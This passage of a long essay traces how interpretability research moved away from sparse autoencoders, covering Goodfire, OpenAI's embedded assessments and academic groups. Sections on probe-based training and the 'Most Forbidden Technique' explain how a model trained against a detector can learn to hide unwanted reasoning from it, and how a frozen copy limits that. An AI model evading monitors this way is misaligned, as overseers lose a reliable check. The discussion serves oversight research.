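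A month after Ember's launch, *AxBench* showed that prompting a model usually steered it much better than an SAE latent did, and Ember's customers could write prompts without Ember. Goodfire still raised $50 million in April 2025, a month after Google DeepMind cut back on SAE research, from a group led by Menlo Ventures that included Anthropic. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists developing Ember as one of the main uses for the money.

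By February 2026, Goodfire was presenting itself differently. *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced that the company had raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Torrence reported for Bloomberg that its total funding was $209 million. The announcement does not mention Ember, and describes a "model design environment" for examining models and their training data, improving their behaviour and monitoring them in use. Goodfire uses this platform for its own research and works on it with a few selected customers. This is closer to consulting than to selling an online service that anyone can try.

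The ambition behind the platform was older than the platform itself. By March 2025, Goodfire already said on its website that safe AI would require "deep understanding and intentional design". The notes to *Don't Fight Backprop*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Balsam and McGrath, describe intentional design as a new pillar that complements reverse-engineering. So Goodfire changed its main product and added a goal, but kept reverse-engineering as a goal too.

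### What customers and partners wanted

Goodfire's clearest commercial use of SAEs was at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. In 2025, Goodfire built probes on SAE latents to detect personal information in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. Ordinary linear probes had usually done better at such tasks, but Google DeepMind's team had acknowledged personal information as the exception, at least when the data was not only in English. Rakuten's users write in both Japanese and English, so the company may have been one of the few customers for whom an SAE made sense.

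In the project it promotes most, Goodfire studied what a model had learned from epigenetic data, which describes chemical changes that affect how cells use their DNA. Prima Mente, a biology company, had trained the model. In January 2026, Goodfire announced that the work had produced a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering such a model. McGrath had earlier helped to extract new chess ideas from the game-playing program AlphaZero and teach them to a grandmaster, which showed that the approach could work.

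Scientific customers want discoveries, and the case for using SAEs is strongest for that kind of work. These customers can also check a result without trusting the interpretability method, for example by testing whether a biomarker predicts the disease in new patients. There is rarely such a clear test for an explanation of why a chatbot gave a certain answer.

Goodfire also names the Mayo Clinic, Microsoft and the Arc Institute, a biology research centre, as partners. A partnership may involve little or no payment, so the list is better evidence of interest in Goodfire's work than of income. In May 2026 the company announced it had passed SOC 2 Type II, an audit of how a business protects its customers' data. Large companies often require this audit before they share data with a supplier, so Goodfire was probably preparing to sell to more of them.

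Goodfire's main argument to makers of language models is that they need something like a debugger. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* gives the example of a ChatGPT update that flattered users too much. Before the release, OpenAI's expert testers had only a vague impression that the model was "off". Better tools might have let OpenAI trace that impression to a specific change in the model and then to the training data that caused it.

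### Choosing what a model learns

McGrath's February 2026 essay for Goodfire, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, sets out the plan to go beyond debugging. Developers usually train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again. McGrath wants them to see what each example would teach the model and choose what it learns.

His illustration is a piece of text that solves simple maths problems in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on such texts gets better at maths and also starts to talk like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire calculates a score for each SAE latent *i*:

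$$s_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_{i,t}\,(g_t \cdot d_i)$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens, $f_{i,t}$ is the latent's strength at token *t*, and $d_i$ is its direction. The gradient $g_t$ measures how the training loss would change with the activation. Training on the text would most affect the latents with scores far from zero. The calculation resembles the one OpenAI's researchers used to trace a single bad answer, but Goodfire applies it to text the model has not yet been trained on.

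For example, in a text of two tokens, a maths latent with strengths of 2 and 1, and gradients of 0.3 and 0.1 along its direction, has a score of (0.6 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.35. A pirate latent with a strength of 3 and a gradient of 0.2 at both tokens has a score of 0.6. The text would therefore affect pirate talk more than maths. In Goodfire's real example, latents for encouraging language and for sentences beginning with "So" also had noticeable scores, though nobody would have meant to teach either.

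McGrath reports that deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails. The text still rewards the model for sounding like a pirate, so the model learns another way to represent pirate talk. He calls this kind of intervention "fighting" the training process and looks for methods that avoid it.

Preventative steering, which he lists among his inspirations, shows how that can work. Suppose fitting the training text takes a pirate strength of 3 and the model's own strength is 0. Ordinary training would raise it to 3. If the researchers instead add 3 by steering during training, the model already fits the text, so training doesn't raise its own strength. When they remove the steering after training, the strength returns to 0, and the model has still learned the maths.

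McGrath acknowledges that a developer could remove pirate talk more simply, for example by rewriting the data. The method would be more useful for lessons that nobody expects, such as the malicious character that GPT-4o picked up from bad advice about cars. He imagines a language model eventually using written principles to review every training example and decide what the new model should learn from it. Goodfire's current techniques handle only fairly simple behaviour.

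Goodfire turned part of this idea into a product in June 2026, when it announced a way to predict what a model would learn from a dataset before training on it, as part of a platform called Silico. Goodfire said that popular datasets of preferred and rejected answers contained examples that would teach models to make things up or ignore safety rules.

McGrath's case for the programme is close to Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach. He finds most interpretability benchmarks unconvincing because they measure things with no clear link to results anyone wants. In training, researchers can judge the tools directly by whether they help produce a better model. But he also thinks this will require pushing interpretability "as far as it can go". He therefore sees practical tests as a route to deep understanding, which DeepMind's team had largely stopped expecting to reach.

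### A probe that rewards honesty

Goodfire's best-known result with language models is cutting one model's hallucinations by half. It used reinforcement learning, which needs a score for each of the model's answers. A program can score the answer to a maths problem, but checking every factual claim in a long reply is slow and expensive. Goodfire instead based the score on a probe that estimates from a model's activations whether the model is hallucinating.

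A model trained against a probe can learn to evade it. Suppose the probe reads only the first of two entries in an activation, and an invented claim produces (0.9, 0.2). Training that penalizes a high first entry might lead the model to stop inventing claims. It might also lead the model to make the same false claims with an activation of (0.1, 0.9), which the probe would not detect.

Goodfire therefore kept a frozen copy of the original model. It runs this copy on the answers that the model in training generates, and applies the probe to the copy's activations. Training cannot alter the copy, so the model's score can improve only if its answers change. McGrath reports that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training. He was surprised that the probe also still worked on the trained model's own activations.

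This is encouraging, but it does not show that probes can withstand direct pressure. The design removes most of that pressure, because the model gains nothing by hiding a signal in its own activations. The model could still learn to phrase false claims so that the copy represents them as true. It could also hallucinate less by saying less, so the result is most impressive if the answers remained equally informative. Goodfire also hopes to sell this method, which is a reason to wait for outside tests.

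The result also suggests that SAEs had stopped being Goodfire's first choice for detecting problems it could already name. Hallucination is one such problem, and Goodfire reports that a probe detected it, which matches the public evidence.

### What a list of features leaves out

McGrath writes that researchers rely heavily on SAEs and similar methods, although these methods do not capture the shape of much of what a model represents. Mathematicians call such a shape a manifold, which in simple cases is a smooth curve or surface.

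For example, suppose a model represents the time on a 12-hour clock as a point on a circle, and an SAE that can use only one latent at a time learns 12 latents, one for each hour. Half past two is 15 degrees from the nearest latent, so the reconstruction loses about 7% of the activation's squared length (sin² 15° ≈ 0.067). More latents would reduce the error, but the dictionary would still be a list that doesn't show that two o'clock is next to three o'clock, or that "three hours later" is the same quarter turn from any starting point.

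The shape also matters for steering. The straight line from twelve o'clock to six o'clock passes through the centre of the circle, which does not represent any time, so adding a fixed direction to the activation may push the model into a state it never normally enters. Someone who knows about the circle can move the activation around it instead. Curves like this might also help explain why larger SAEs keep splitting latents into finer ones, since there is no natural place to stop dividing a curve.

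A related problem is that an SAE processes each token's activation separately, even though the meaning of a text builds up over many tokens. In November 2025 Goodfire published *Priors in Time*, whose subtitle refers to "missing inductive biases", meaning useful assumptions that interpretability methods lack.

Activations, whatever their shape, show only what a model represents at a given moment. Training changes the weights, so a company that wants to control training also needs to know what the weights do. McGrath hopes to use stochastic parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into parts so that only a few parts matter for any one input. A tiny layer could split like this:

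$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the input (1, 0), the output is (2, 0) with or without the second part, so the first part alone explains this case. For the input (0, 1), only the second part matters. In a real model, the parts are mixed together and the method has to learn them. The method is called stochastic because it learns them by randomly weakening the parts that seem unnecessary and checking that the output stays the same.

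Neither approach was ready to replace SAEs in February 2026. McGrath wrote that researchers did not yet know how to describe or use manifolds without a lot of effort, and he presented work on parameters as something the field still had to do. His frankness about SAEs is also less risky than it looks, because a company that has just raised money to develop new methods benefits from explaining why the old ones fall short.

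### The objection to training on interpretability

Some AI safety researchers think nobody should use interpretability in training. A LessWrong post, *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, asks whether Goodfire is using what critics call "The Most Forbidden Technique". If developers penalize a model whenever a detector finds unwanted reasoning, the model may learn to do the same reasoning in a form the detector misses, which would leave the model no safer and the detector no longer working.

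Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten has a hidden problem, and a test finds 90% of these problems while wrongly flagging 10% of sound models. When a model passes, the chance that it has a hidden problem falls from 10% to about 1.2%. If training against the test reduces the share of problems it finds to 20%, a pass lowers the chance only to 9%. The developers would see more models pass but learn almost nothing from a pass.

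This would undermine the plan Amodei described in 2025 to keep interpretability as an independent test of the finished model. Some critics value the slow cycle of training and testing that McGrath wants to replace. As long as developers do not train on a model's internals, they have some assurance that training has not shaped those internals to look good.

McGrath accepts that there is a real tension. He mainly suggests using some methods for training and different ones for testing. Training methods have to run constantly, so they must use little compute, and he suggests SAEs, transcoders and parameter decomposition. Developers test a finished model only once before release, so they can use slower methods, such as activation oracles or AI agents that investigate it at length. He concedes that if all the methods depend on the same assumption about how models represent things, a problem that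 one method misses may be missed by the others too. He calls every proposed solution hypothetical and wants extensive tests before anyone uses one on a leading model.

One reader of the LessWrong post thought that choosing among the lessons in an example was structurally different from punishing bad thoughts, but did not know whether the difference was enough. Another reader of *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, who took no position on Goodfire, argued that some kinds of AI might become safer if interpretability fed into their rewards, and suggested human compassion as a possible model. Preventative steering and the frozen copy put less pressure on a model to hide than a direct penalty would. It is much harder to test whether that remains true for a model that can understand how its developers are training it.

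### OpenAI's offer and the embedded assessment

The Information reported that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire after the security breaches of summer 2026, that Sam Altman took part, and that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. That was over four times Goodfire's valuation in February. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* says Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Goodfire.

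OpenAI did not buy Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a second-hand account that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in another way. "More valuable" could refer to safety, profit or both. An independent Goodfire can work with OpenAI's competitors, which would help with either.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from Goodfire and three other organisations would work inside the company. Depending on the task, the assessors can use source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training, and can talk to the researchers responsible. The rules for assessors cover conflicts of interest, how disputes are settled and what they may publish.

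The organisations have different jobs. METR, for example, is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms for those two organisations, which are useful to compare with Goodfire's.

| Organisation | What it examines | Time | Who receives the findings |
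|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI's controls | Four months, with six people | The public, in two reports |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture bad behaviour | Six weeks | OpenAI and the public |
| Goodfire | Problems in training runs, using its own platform | – | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published along the way |

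Apollo also secured the right to explain the limits on its work. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Goodfire's role is more like a supplier's, since its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements. Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work, though he was glad OpenAI was getting the help.

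Critics complained about the access all four were given. In September Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. It also said it expects to work more closely with them.

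These restrictions matter less for Goodfire than for an independent inspector, because a team that debugs training runs mostly needs the models and the data. But the arrangement leaves Goodfire in a weak position to tell the public that OpenAI's models are unsafe, because Goodfire works for OpenAI, and OpenAI recently tried to buy it.

The talks show that at least one AI company, OpenAI, was prepared to consider spending billions on interpretability in 2026, after incidents that its existing tools had not prevented. That is also evidence against the simple explanation that AI companies lost interest in interpretability because it was unprofitable. Concern about safety or reputation could explain OpenAI's interest, but neither implies that it wanted SAEs, which its own researchers already knew how to build.

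### Did Goodfire defend SAEs or drop them?

Goodfire raised money for Ember after the negative results on SAEs were public, and it used SAE latents at Rakuten later that year. In February 2026 McGrath still described sparse dictionary methods, the family that includes SAEs, as the most successful interpretability tools so far, and he used an SAE for the pirate example. We would expect this from a company with a stake in SAEs.

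But by then Goodfire had stopped presenting the SAE as its product. In its funding announcement it promised fewer hallucinations and new scientific discoveries, and McGrath wrote that the company was not attached to any one technique. Customers who pay for a result have little reason to care which method produced it, so the company has less to lose by changing methods.

The remaining uses of SAEs mostly follow the pattern in the public tests. Steering with chosen features, the main attraction of Ember, is no longer central. A probe detects hallucinations, a known problem, while an SAE helps to show what a model might unexpectedly learn from a text. Rakuten is the main exception. Shared evidence predicts this division well, but product pressure can explain part of it too. McGrath's reason for using SAEs in training is that they are cheap to run, though cost might lead another company to avoid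 them in its live monitors.

Other organisations that offer tools for examining AI have put more emphasis on behaviour. Apollo Research now has a monitoring product called Watcher. Transluce offers Docent, which helps people analyse what AI agents do. Neither organisation depends on interpretability for its income as Goodfire does, so the comparison is only rough, but their products suggest demand for tools that do not require decoding a model's activations.

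Scientific and commercial reasons are harder to separate at Goodfire than at the large AI companies. Google DeepMind could publish a poor result for SAEs without losing a customer. For Goodfire, a test showing that prompting steers a model better than an SAE does is both evidence about neural networks and a sign that customers have a free alternative to one of its products.

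## Academic and non-profit groups, which have no model to sell

Universities and non-profits help test the product-pressure explanation because they have no model to run cheaply and no launch to prepare for. If they turned away from SAEs when the companies did, and for the same reasons, we do not need commercial pressure to explain the change. Their response was mixed. University researchers published some of the earliest criticism of SAEs, before Google DeepMind cut back its work on them. But papers on SAEs kept appearing in 2026, and few academics seem to have adopted DeepMind's pragmatic goal.

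### How much researchers still publish on SAEs

The most detailed count of SAE studies comes from the University of Luxembourg. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies that applied SAEs to language models and language technology, one of which dates from 2023.

| Main topic | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 12 October |
|---|---|---|---|
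| Designing dictionaries | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Methods for studying features | 4 | 13 | 16 |
| Circuits and reasoning | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Safety and alignment | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Knowledge and retrieval | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Linguistic structure | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Text analysis | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Speech and images | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| All topics | 18 | 53 | 66 |

Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that these figures describe the papers they selected and are not a growth curve. Their selection includes some company papers, and they date each study by its published version, so a paper from early 2026 may report work that began before the negative results. That delay cannot explain all of the 2026 total, because at least five of the studies first appeared as preprints between May and September 2026, more than a year after DeepMind cut back.

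The mix of topics changed more clearly than the total. Work on designing better dictionaries fell from 28% of the studies in 2024 to 23% in 2025 and 15% in 2026, while work on speech and images rose from zero to 17%. At least 64 of the 138 studies used or compared existing dictionaries instead of mainly building new ones. The numbers are small, but they fit DeepMind's March 2025 decision to do less work on improving SAEs.

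A second count comes from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), whose reviewers went through a year of alignment papers and spent about two hours on each research area. Its *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* page lists 44 papers on sparse coding, the family of methods that includes SAEs, which is more than for any other kind of interpretability. It lists 33 on reverse engineering and only three on pragmatic interpretability.

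The figure of three is misleading because DeepMind did not announce its pragmatic approach until December. The reviewers also listed similar work separately, including 11 papers on detecting lies and 11 on monitoring concepts. Together these come to 25, still well below 44.

Neither count shows that SAEs kept their share of a growing field. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched the Web of Science database for "mechanistic interpretability", the usual name for research into how models work internally, and found three publications from 2022, nine from 2023 and 23 from 2024. In a field growing that fast, the number of SAE papers could rise even if most newcomers chose other methods.

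### Groups that turned to other methods

Some of the strongest critics were at Stanford. Christopher Potts, who co-wrote *AxBench*, wrote in August 2024 that the field seemed to be converging on SAEs too soon, because they had no record of successes that justified neglecting the alternatives. He recalls this in *Methodological disaster zone* (Potts, 2026), a comic song about the dispute, published with long and mostly serious notes.

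Two other *AxBench* authors, Aryaman Arora and Zhengxuan Wu, later questioned whether researchers need SAEs at all. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), written with the non-profit research lab Transluce, found that a model's own neurons can describe its computations about as sparsely as SAE latents do. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. The team also revisited a task that Anthropic had studied with transcoders, in which a model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons that represented the step from city to state, and steering those neurons changed the model's answer.

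Neurons come with the model, so this method needs no extra training. Potts's personal opinion is that it might work because many newer language models process activations with "gated" functions like those in one SAE design, so their blocks of neurons may already act rather like SAEs.

Potts's group also works on causal methods, which test a specific idea about what a model is doing. Suppose a model answers 2 × (3 + 5) = 16, and researchers suspect that certain activations hold the sum in brackets. They run the model on a second problem, 3 × (2 + 1) = 9, and copy those activations from the second run into the first. If the researchers are right, the model should now answer 2 × 3 = 6, which is not the answer to either problem.

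A method called Distributed Alignment Search learns which directions to copy. If *b* is the activation from the first run, *s* is the one from the second, and the rows of *R* are the learned directions, the new activation is

$$b' = b + R^{\top}(Rs - Rb)$$

For example, let *b* be (8, 1) and *s* be (3, 5), and let *R* contain the single direction (1, 0). The new activation is (3, 1), so the sum changes from 8 to 3 and everything else stays the same.

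Potts devotes the song's second verse to the problems with these causal methods. Researchers must already have an idea to test, so the methods do not replace SAEs for finding concepts nobody has thought of. Researchers also need closely matched examples, and a large network has so many possible directions that a powerful search can find one that fits almost any idea.

EleutherAI, a non-profit that helped to introduce SAEs, did not move as far away from them. In January 2025, its researchers reported that transcoders were easier to interpret than SAEs. Apolo, a company blog, calls this an important contribution to Anthropic's circuit tracing, which used transcoders two months later. Anthropic might have used transcoders anyway, since Potts notes that its researchers had already published work on a generalised transcoder in 2024. EleutherAI also kept studying SAEs and related sparse methods.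 Nora Belrose, one of its researchers, co-wrote five of the 2025 papers in Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding* list.

Lee Sharkey's group moved away from SAEs for theoretical reasons, according to an essay by Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an interpretability researcher. The group doubted that models represent concepts the way SAEs assume, and began to decompose a model's weights instead of its activations. Sharkey and colleagues had already listed the lack of solid theoretical foundations as a problem for existing decomposition methods in a January 2025 review. These reasons were scientific but did not depend on the test results that came out over the next two months.

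### Groups that improved SAEs or found new uses for them

Other researchers treated the poor results as a problem to solve. Jørgensen and Hansen, at the Technical University of Denmark, chose latents more carefully and got much better steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues, most of them at universities in Hong Kong and Shenzhen, trained 90 SAEs of five designs on three open models to test whether SAEs with more readable latents are also better for steering (*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, 2026).

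*Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used an SAE to improve the simpler methods that had outperformed SAEs. A steering direction learned from examples also picks up irrelevant features of those examples. The researchers found the latents that best distinguished examples with and without the concept, strengthened them, and rebuilt the activations before calculating the direction. Steering succeeded 4–16% more often across six difficult concepts.

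Theorists have studied when an SAE can find the right features by creating artificial data from a known list of features and checking how many the SAE recovers. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one experiment with 128 features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 latents at a time but only 23.4% when it could use 50. A newer method recovered all of the features when its assumptions about how often they occur were right, and 3.9% when they were wrong. Nobody knows the correct settings for a real language model, so an SAE may perform poorly because its settings are wrong rather than because the task is impossible.

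SAEs also spread to fields where their users have little interest in AI safety. In 2024, Elana Simon and James Zou used them to find features in protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which cites their work, argues for training SAEs on data from a single field. Other researchers have used SAEs to study data rather than the model, by describing what people prefer when they compare chatbot answers.

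These new uses do not overturn the earlier results. In a 2026 test described by Lamsiyah and colleagues, researchers steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer in a chosen language. A direction calculated from ordinary activations scored 84.5, and one from SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap. Another team used an SAE to remove information about language from text representations, which helped a search system match documents by meaning across languages. After comparing such studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a supervised probe when the target is known. They consider SAEs more useful when researchers want a reusable set of features for discovery or for many questions. DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have used SAEs in a similar way.

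### What academics have to gain

Researchers with no product to sell are not necessarily neutral, because they need publications, and papers attract attention when they show a fashionable method losing or a new one winning. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues introduced their own method, ReFT-r1, which did much better than SAEs. That gave them a stake in the comparison, although they also reported that prompting steered better than ReFT-r1.

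Potts thinks benchmarks matter more to outsiders because people pay attention to Anthropic's ideas regardless of benchmark results, while most other researchers have to do well on a benchmark to be noticed. His group made *AxBench* in a few months with very little money.

Training a large set of SAEs is expensive. Potts estimated the cost of repeating the first Gemma Scope, which took about 6.3 × 10²² operations. A rented chip that performs 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would need about 175,000 hours. At $1.20–$2.00 an hour, that would cost $210,000–$350,000, excluding the cost of running Gemma or storing its activations.

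Using SAEs that someone else has trained costs far less. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), for instance, relied partly on SAEs that EleutherAI had released for Pythia models with only 70 million and 160 million parameters. Free SAEs can keep the method popular after the evidence for it has weakened, because a student can start a project with them immediately. DeepMind's release of Gemma Scope 2 therefore probably supported academic SAE research after the company had reduced its own.

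Low budgets can also push researchers away from SAEs. Arora and colleagues emphasise that their neuron method adds no training cost, and Potts argues that thousands of small supervised models can be cheaper than one large SAE. As with the companies, when researchers switch to a method that is cheaper and also tests well, the switch does not show whether cost or test results mattered more.

Funders are another possible influence. Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for Arb Research's work, and Arb also lists it as a funder of several areas of safety research. Apollo Research prepared the January 2025 review of open problems for another funder, Schmidt Sciences. A funder that expects dangerous AI soon may prefer projects with quick results, so grants could put a university group under the same safety urgency as DeepMind. Neither Arb's work nor the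 review reports that a funder asked anyone to drop SAEs.

Non-profits that study the most capable models also need access to them. Transluce is taking no payment for its assessment at OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. These terms do not concern SAEs, but they show that a group with no model to sell can still depend on a company.

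### The case that researchers gave up too soon

In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that the field overcorrected. He was at the non-profit FAR.AI when he contributed to the January 2025 review. SAEs had not helped his own research, because he studied networks small enough to analyse by hand. He had also missed the excitement of 2024, which he says spared him the disappointment.

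He mainly argues that fully understanding language models requires finding the concepts they use, and that SAEs are the best attempt so far. He accepts that SAEs miss a lot, and says they explain about 80% of the variance. But he thinks researchers can use an imperfect SAE if they keep track of what it misses.

In the earlier colour example, the activation was (2, 0.2) and the SAE rebuilt it as (2, 0), leaving an error of (0, 0.2). If researchers replaced the activation with (1, 0) to see what happens when red drops to 1, they would also delete the error, and so test two changes at once. Adding the error back gives (1, 0.2), which changes only red. Researchers can also treat the error as a separate part of a circuit and test whether the model's answer depends on it. If it does, the SAE has missed something important. Both methods keep the error in the analysis, but they do not explain what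 the SAE missed.

Garriga-Alonso also thinks people read too much into the experiment by Heap and colleagues, in which latents from random models scored about as well as those from some trained models. He attributes this result more to the automatic descriptions than to the SAEs, and expects the descriptions to improve as language models get better at writing them.

He suggests that an SAE could use earlier tokens to decide which latents should be active, or that researchers could keep adding latents and discard those that don't help. He also says the assumption that each concept is a single direction may be wrong, in which case a better theory might make the method work. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe later SAEs that take account of the order of a text, and others that look for curves or larger spaces instead of single directions.

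Garriga-Alonso's case is weakest where he claims that there is no alternative to SAEs. Arora and colleagues looked for a model's concepts in its neurons, and Sharkey's group looked for its mechanisms in its weights. Someone can share his goal and still think SAEs are the wrong way to reach it. His argument works better against people who concluded from a few tests of detection and steering that SAEs are useless for everything.

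Potts makes a similar complaint from the other side of the dispute. He compares the change of mood to learning that a jigsaw is good only for cutting curves and deciding that carpentry is useless. He also thinks DeepMind gave full reverse-engineering very little time, about four years, when the task might reasonably take 40 or even 400. He accepts that smaller projects make more sense for a team whose main concern is safety.

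### Research on how models work continued

Many academics never relied on SAEs to fully reverse-engineer models. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* page roughly estimates that the equivalent of 100–200 people worked full-time in that area in 2025, compared with 50–100 in sparse coding. Both figures include company staff. The listed projects include working out how models track a story character's beliefs and how a small network plans its moves in the puzzle game Sokoban.

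Some groups are looking for a more basic theory. Jesse Hoogland of the non-profit Timaeus, Daniel Murfet of the University of Melbourne and their co-authors study small language models using "susceptibilities", an idea from physics. They measure how parts of a model respond to slight changes in the data, and use the responses to work out the model's structure. This work has no obvious product, and it may take years to learn whether it applies to the largest models.

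At Northeastern University, Bau answered DeepMind's December 2025 statement by defending his lab's wider aims. One is to detect when a model's output differs from what it represents internally, which is close to DeepMind's programme. He considers this less important than helping people learn from AI, so that they still understand the world when machines do much of the thinking. His third aim is to find out what thinking and meaning are. Someone with these aims has much less reason to drop a method because a linear probe detects harmful requests more accurately than it does.

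### Whether academics followed the evidence or the labs

In January 2025, Wu and colleagues at Stanford released *AxBench*, and EleutherAI's researchers showed that SAEs trained on the same data learn different latents. DeepMind cut back its SAE research in March, citing failures found by other groups. The critics at Stanford and EleutherAI therefore did not copy DeepMind, and outside researchers had some influence on the company.

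The rest of the field seems to have needed DeepMind's example before changing its mind about SAEs. Potts says most negative evaluations had little effect until influential supporters of SAEs began to criticise the method, and that opinion then changed abruptly. Garriga-Alonso also identifies DeepMind's announcement as the turning point. Both are giving personal impressions, but their agreement is some evidence because they disagree about the value of SAEs.

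Paying more attention to DeepMind may have been rational. Researchers with a rival method are likely to publish bad news about SAEs, while a team that has spent a year building SAEs has reasons not to. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival would report a failure with probability 0.8 if SAEs are poor and 0.4 if they are good, and that a team of supporters would do so with probabilities 0.5 and 0.05. The rival's report would double the odds that SAEs are poor, while the supporters' report would multiply them by ten. A careful reader could therefore respond much more strongly to DeepMind without simply deferring to a famous lab. That would not justify ignoring the earlier criticism or suddenly losing interest in discovery, which DeepMind's experiment had not tested.

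The academics are also not entirely separate from the companies. Neel Nanda of DeepMind co-wrote 12 of the 44 sparse-coding papers from 2025, often with researchers outside the company. If he encouraged those researchers to try SAEs and later to try something else, their choices would match DeepMind's without being independent evidence. He co-wrote only two of the 33 papers on reverse engineering, so academics' continued interest in that goal owes less to DeepMind and did not depend on its approval.

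In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team invited researchers in universities and companies to join it in changing goals, and Nanda presented the case at a FAR.AI event the next day. Potts says the statement made people around him more sceptical of interpretability as a whole. But the amount of work on circuits and reasoning in the Luxembourg survey increased in 2026, and neither Bau nor Potts accepted that the larger goal had been fairly tested.

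Researchers with nothing to sell found that SAEs were poor at detecting and steering known concepts, and some of them moved to other methods, so commercial pressure is not needed to explain why Google DeepMind did the same. The evidence is less clear about why the companies moved away from the goal of full reverse-engineering. Google DeepMind's team was alone in doing so in December 2025. Anthropic continued circuit tracing and announced a similar change of goal only a year later, while many academics carried on. Both companies had commercial products, but they also had direct access to the most capable models and more reason to fear what those models might soon do. Academics differed from them in all these ways, so comparing the two groups cannot separate the effect of product pressure from that of safety urgency.

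## How independent the cases are and which records would settle the question

Comparing five organisations is most useful if each decided independently. But interpretability is a small field, and many of the people who tested, built or gave up on SAEs at one organisation had worked at another or soon would. The organisations also share investors, models and software. Their five decisions are therefore much weaker evidence than five separate experiments would be, and most of the records that could explain each decision are private.

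### People who moved

The February 2025 study of 113 classification tasks is less independent than it looks. Its lead authors, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, were both at MIT, but Kantamneni notes on LessWrong that they did the work in Neel Nanda's stream of the MATS training programme. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind cut back on SAEs a month after the study came out.

Both authors then joined AI companies. Kantamneni was still a master's student at MIT in April 2025, according to SCAI's *Subhash Kantamneni* (2025), a contributor page from a Singapore conference on AI. In May 2026 he was a lead author of Anthropic's NLA paper. Engels went to Google DeepMind, according to MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, and co-wrote the team's December 2025 statement. Affiliations on papers and profiles give rough dates for these and other moves.

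| Person | Earlier | Later | Limits on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subhash Kantamneni | MIT, study of 113 tasks | Anthropic, NLAs | April 2025 to May 2026 |
| Joshua Engels | MIT, study of 113 tasks | Google DeepMind | February to December 2025 |
| Dan Mossing | OpenAI, SAEs and sparse models | Anthropic, NLAs | November 2025 to May 2026 |
| Jacob Coxon | OpenAI, sparse models | Anthropic, until he resigned | November 2025 to September 2026 |
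| Stefan Heimersheim | Apollo Research, then FAR.AI | Google DeepMind | February 2026 or later |

Nanda recalls in *About Me* that he used to work at Anthropic under the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. Goodfire's co-founder Tom McGrath came from Google DeepMind, and its researcher Nick Cammarata came from OpenAI. Goodfire says its staff include founding members of the interpretability efforts at both companies.

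People also changed jobs within a company. In early June 2026, Arthur Conmy was still at Google DeepMind but described his work as post-training to better align Gemini. Post-training is the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, and Engels now works on it too. Two researchers who had helped test SAEs were therefore working closer to the company's main product, although aligning Gemini is also a safety goal.

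Researchers who change labs can bring evidence, preferences or both. When Kantamneni joined Anthropic, the company gained someone who knew exactly how SAEs had failed as probes, but who might also have favoured other methods for reasons unrelated to those results. A company may also hire people because it has already decided to move away from SAEs. Mossing, who went from OpenAI to Anthropic, is most interested in "simple, practical interpretability approaches", according to MATS. He could have helped push Anthropic towards such approaches, or he could have been drawn to Anthropic because it was already moving towards them.

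### Tests with the same authors

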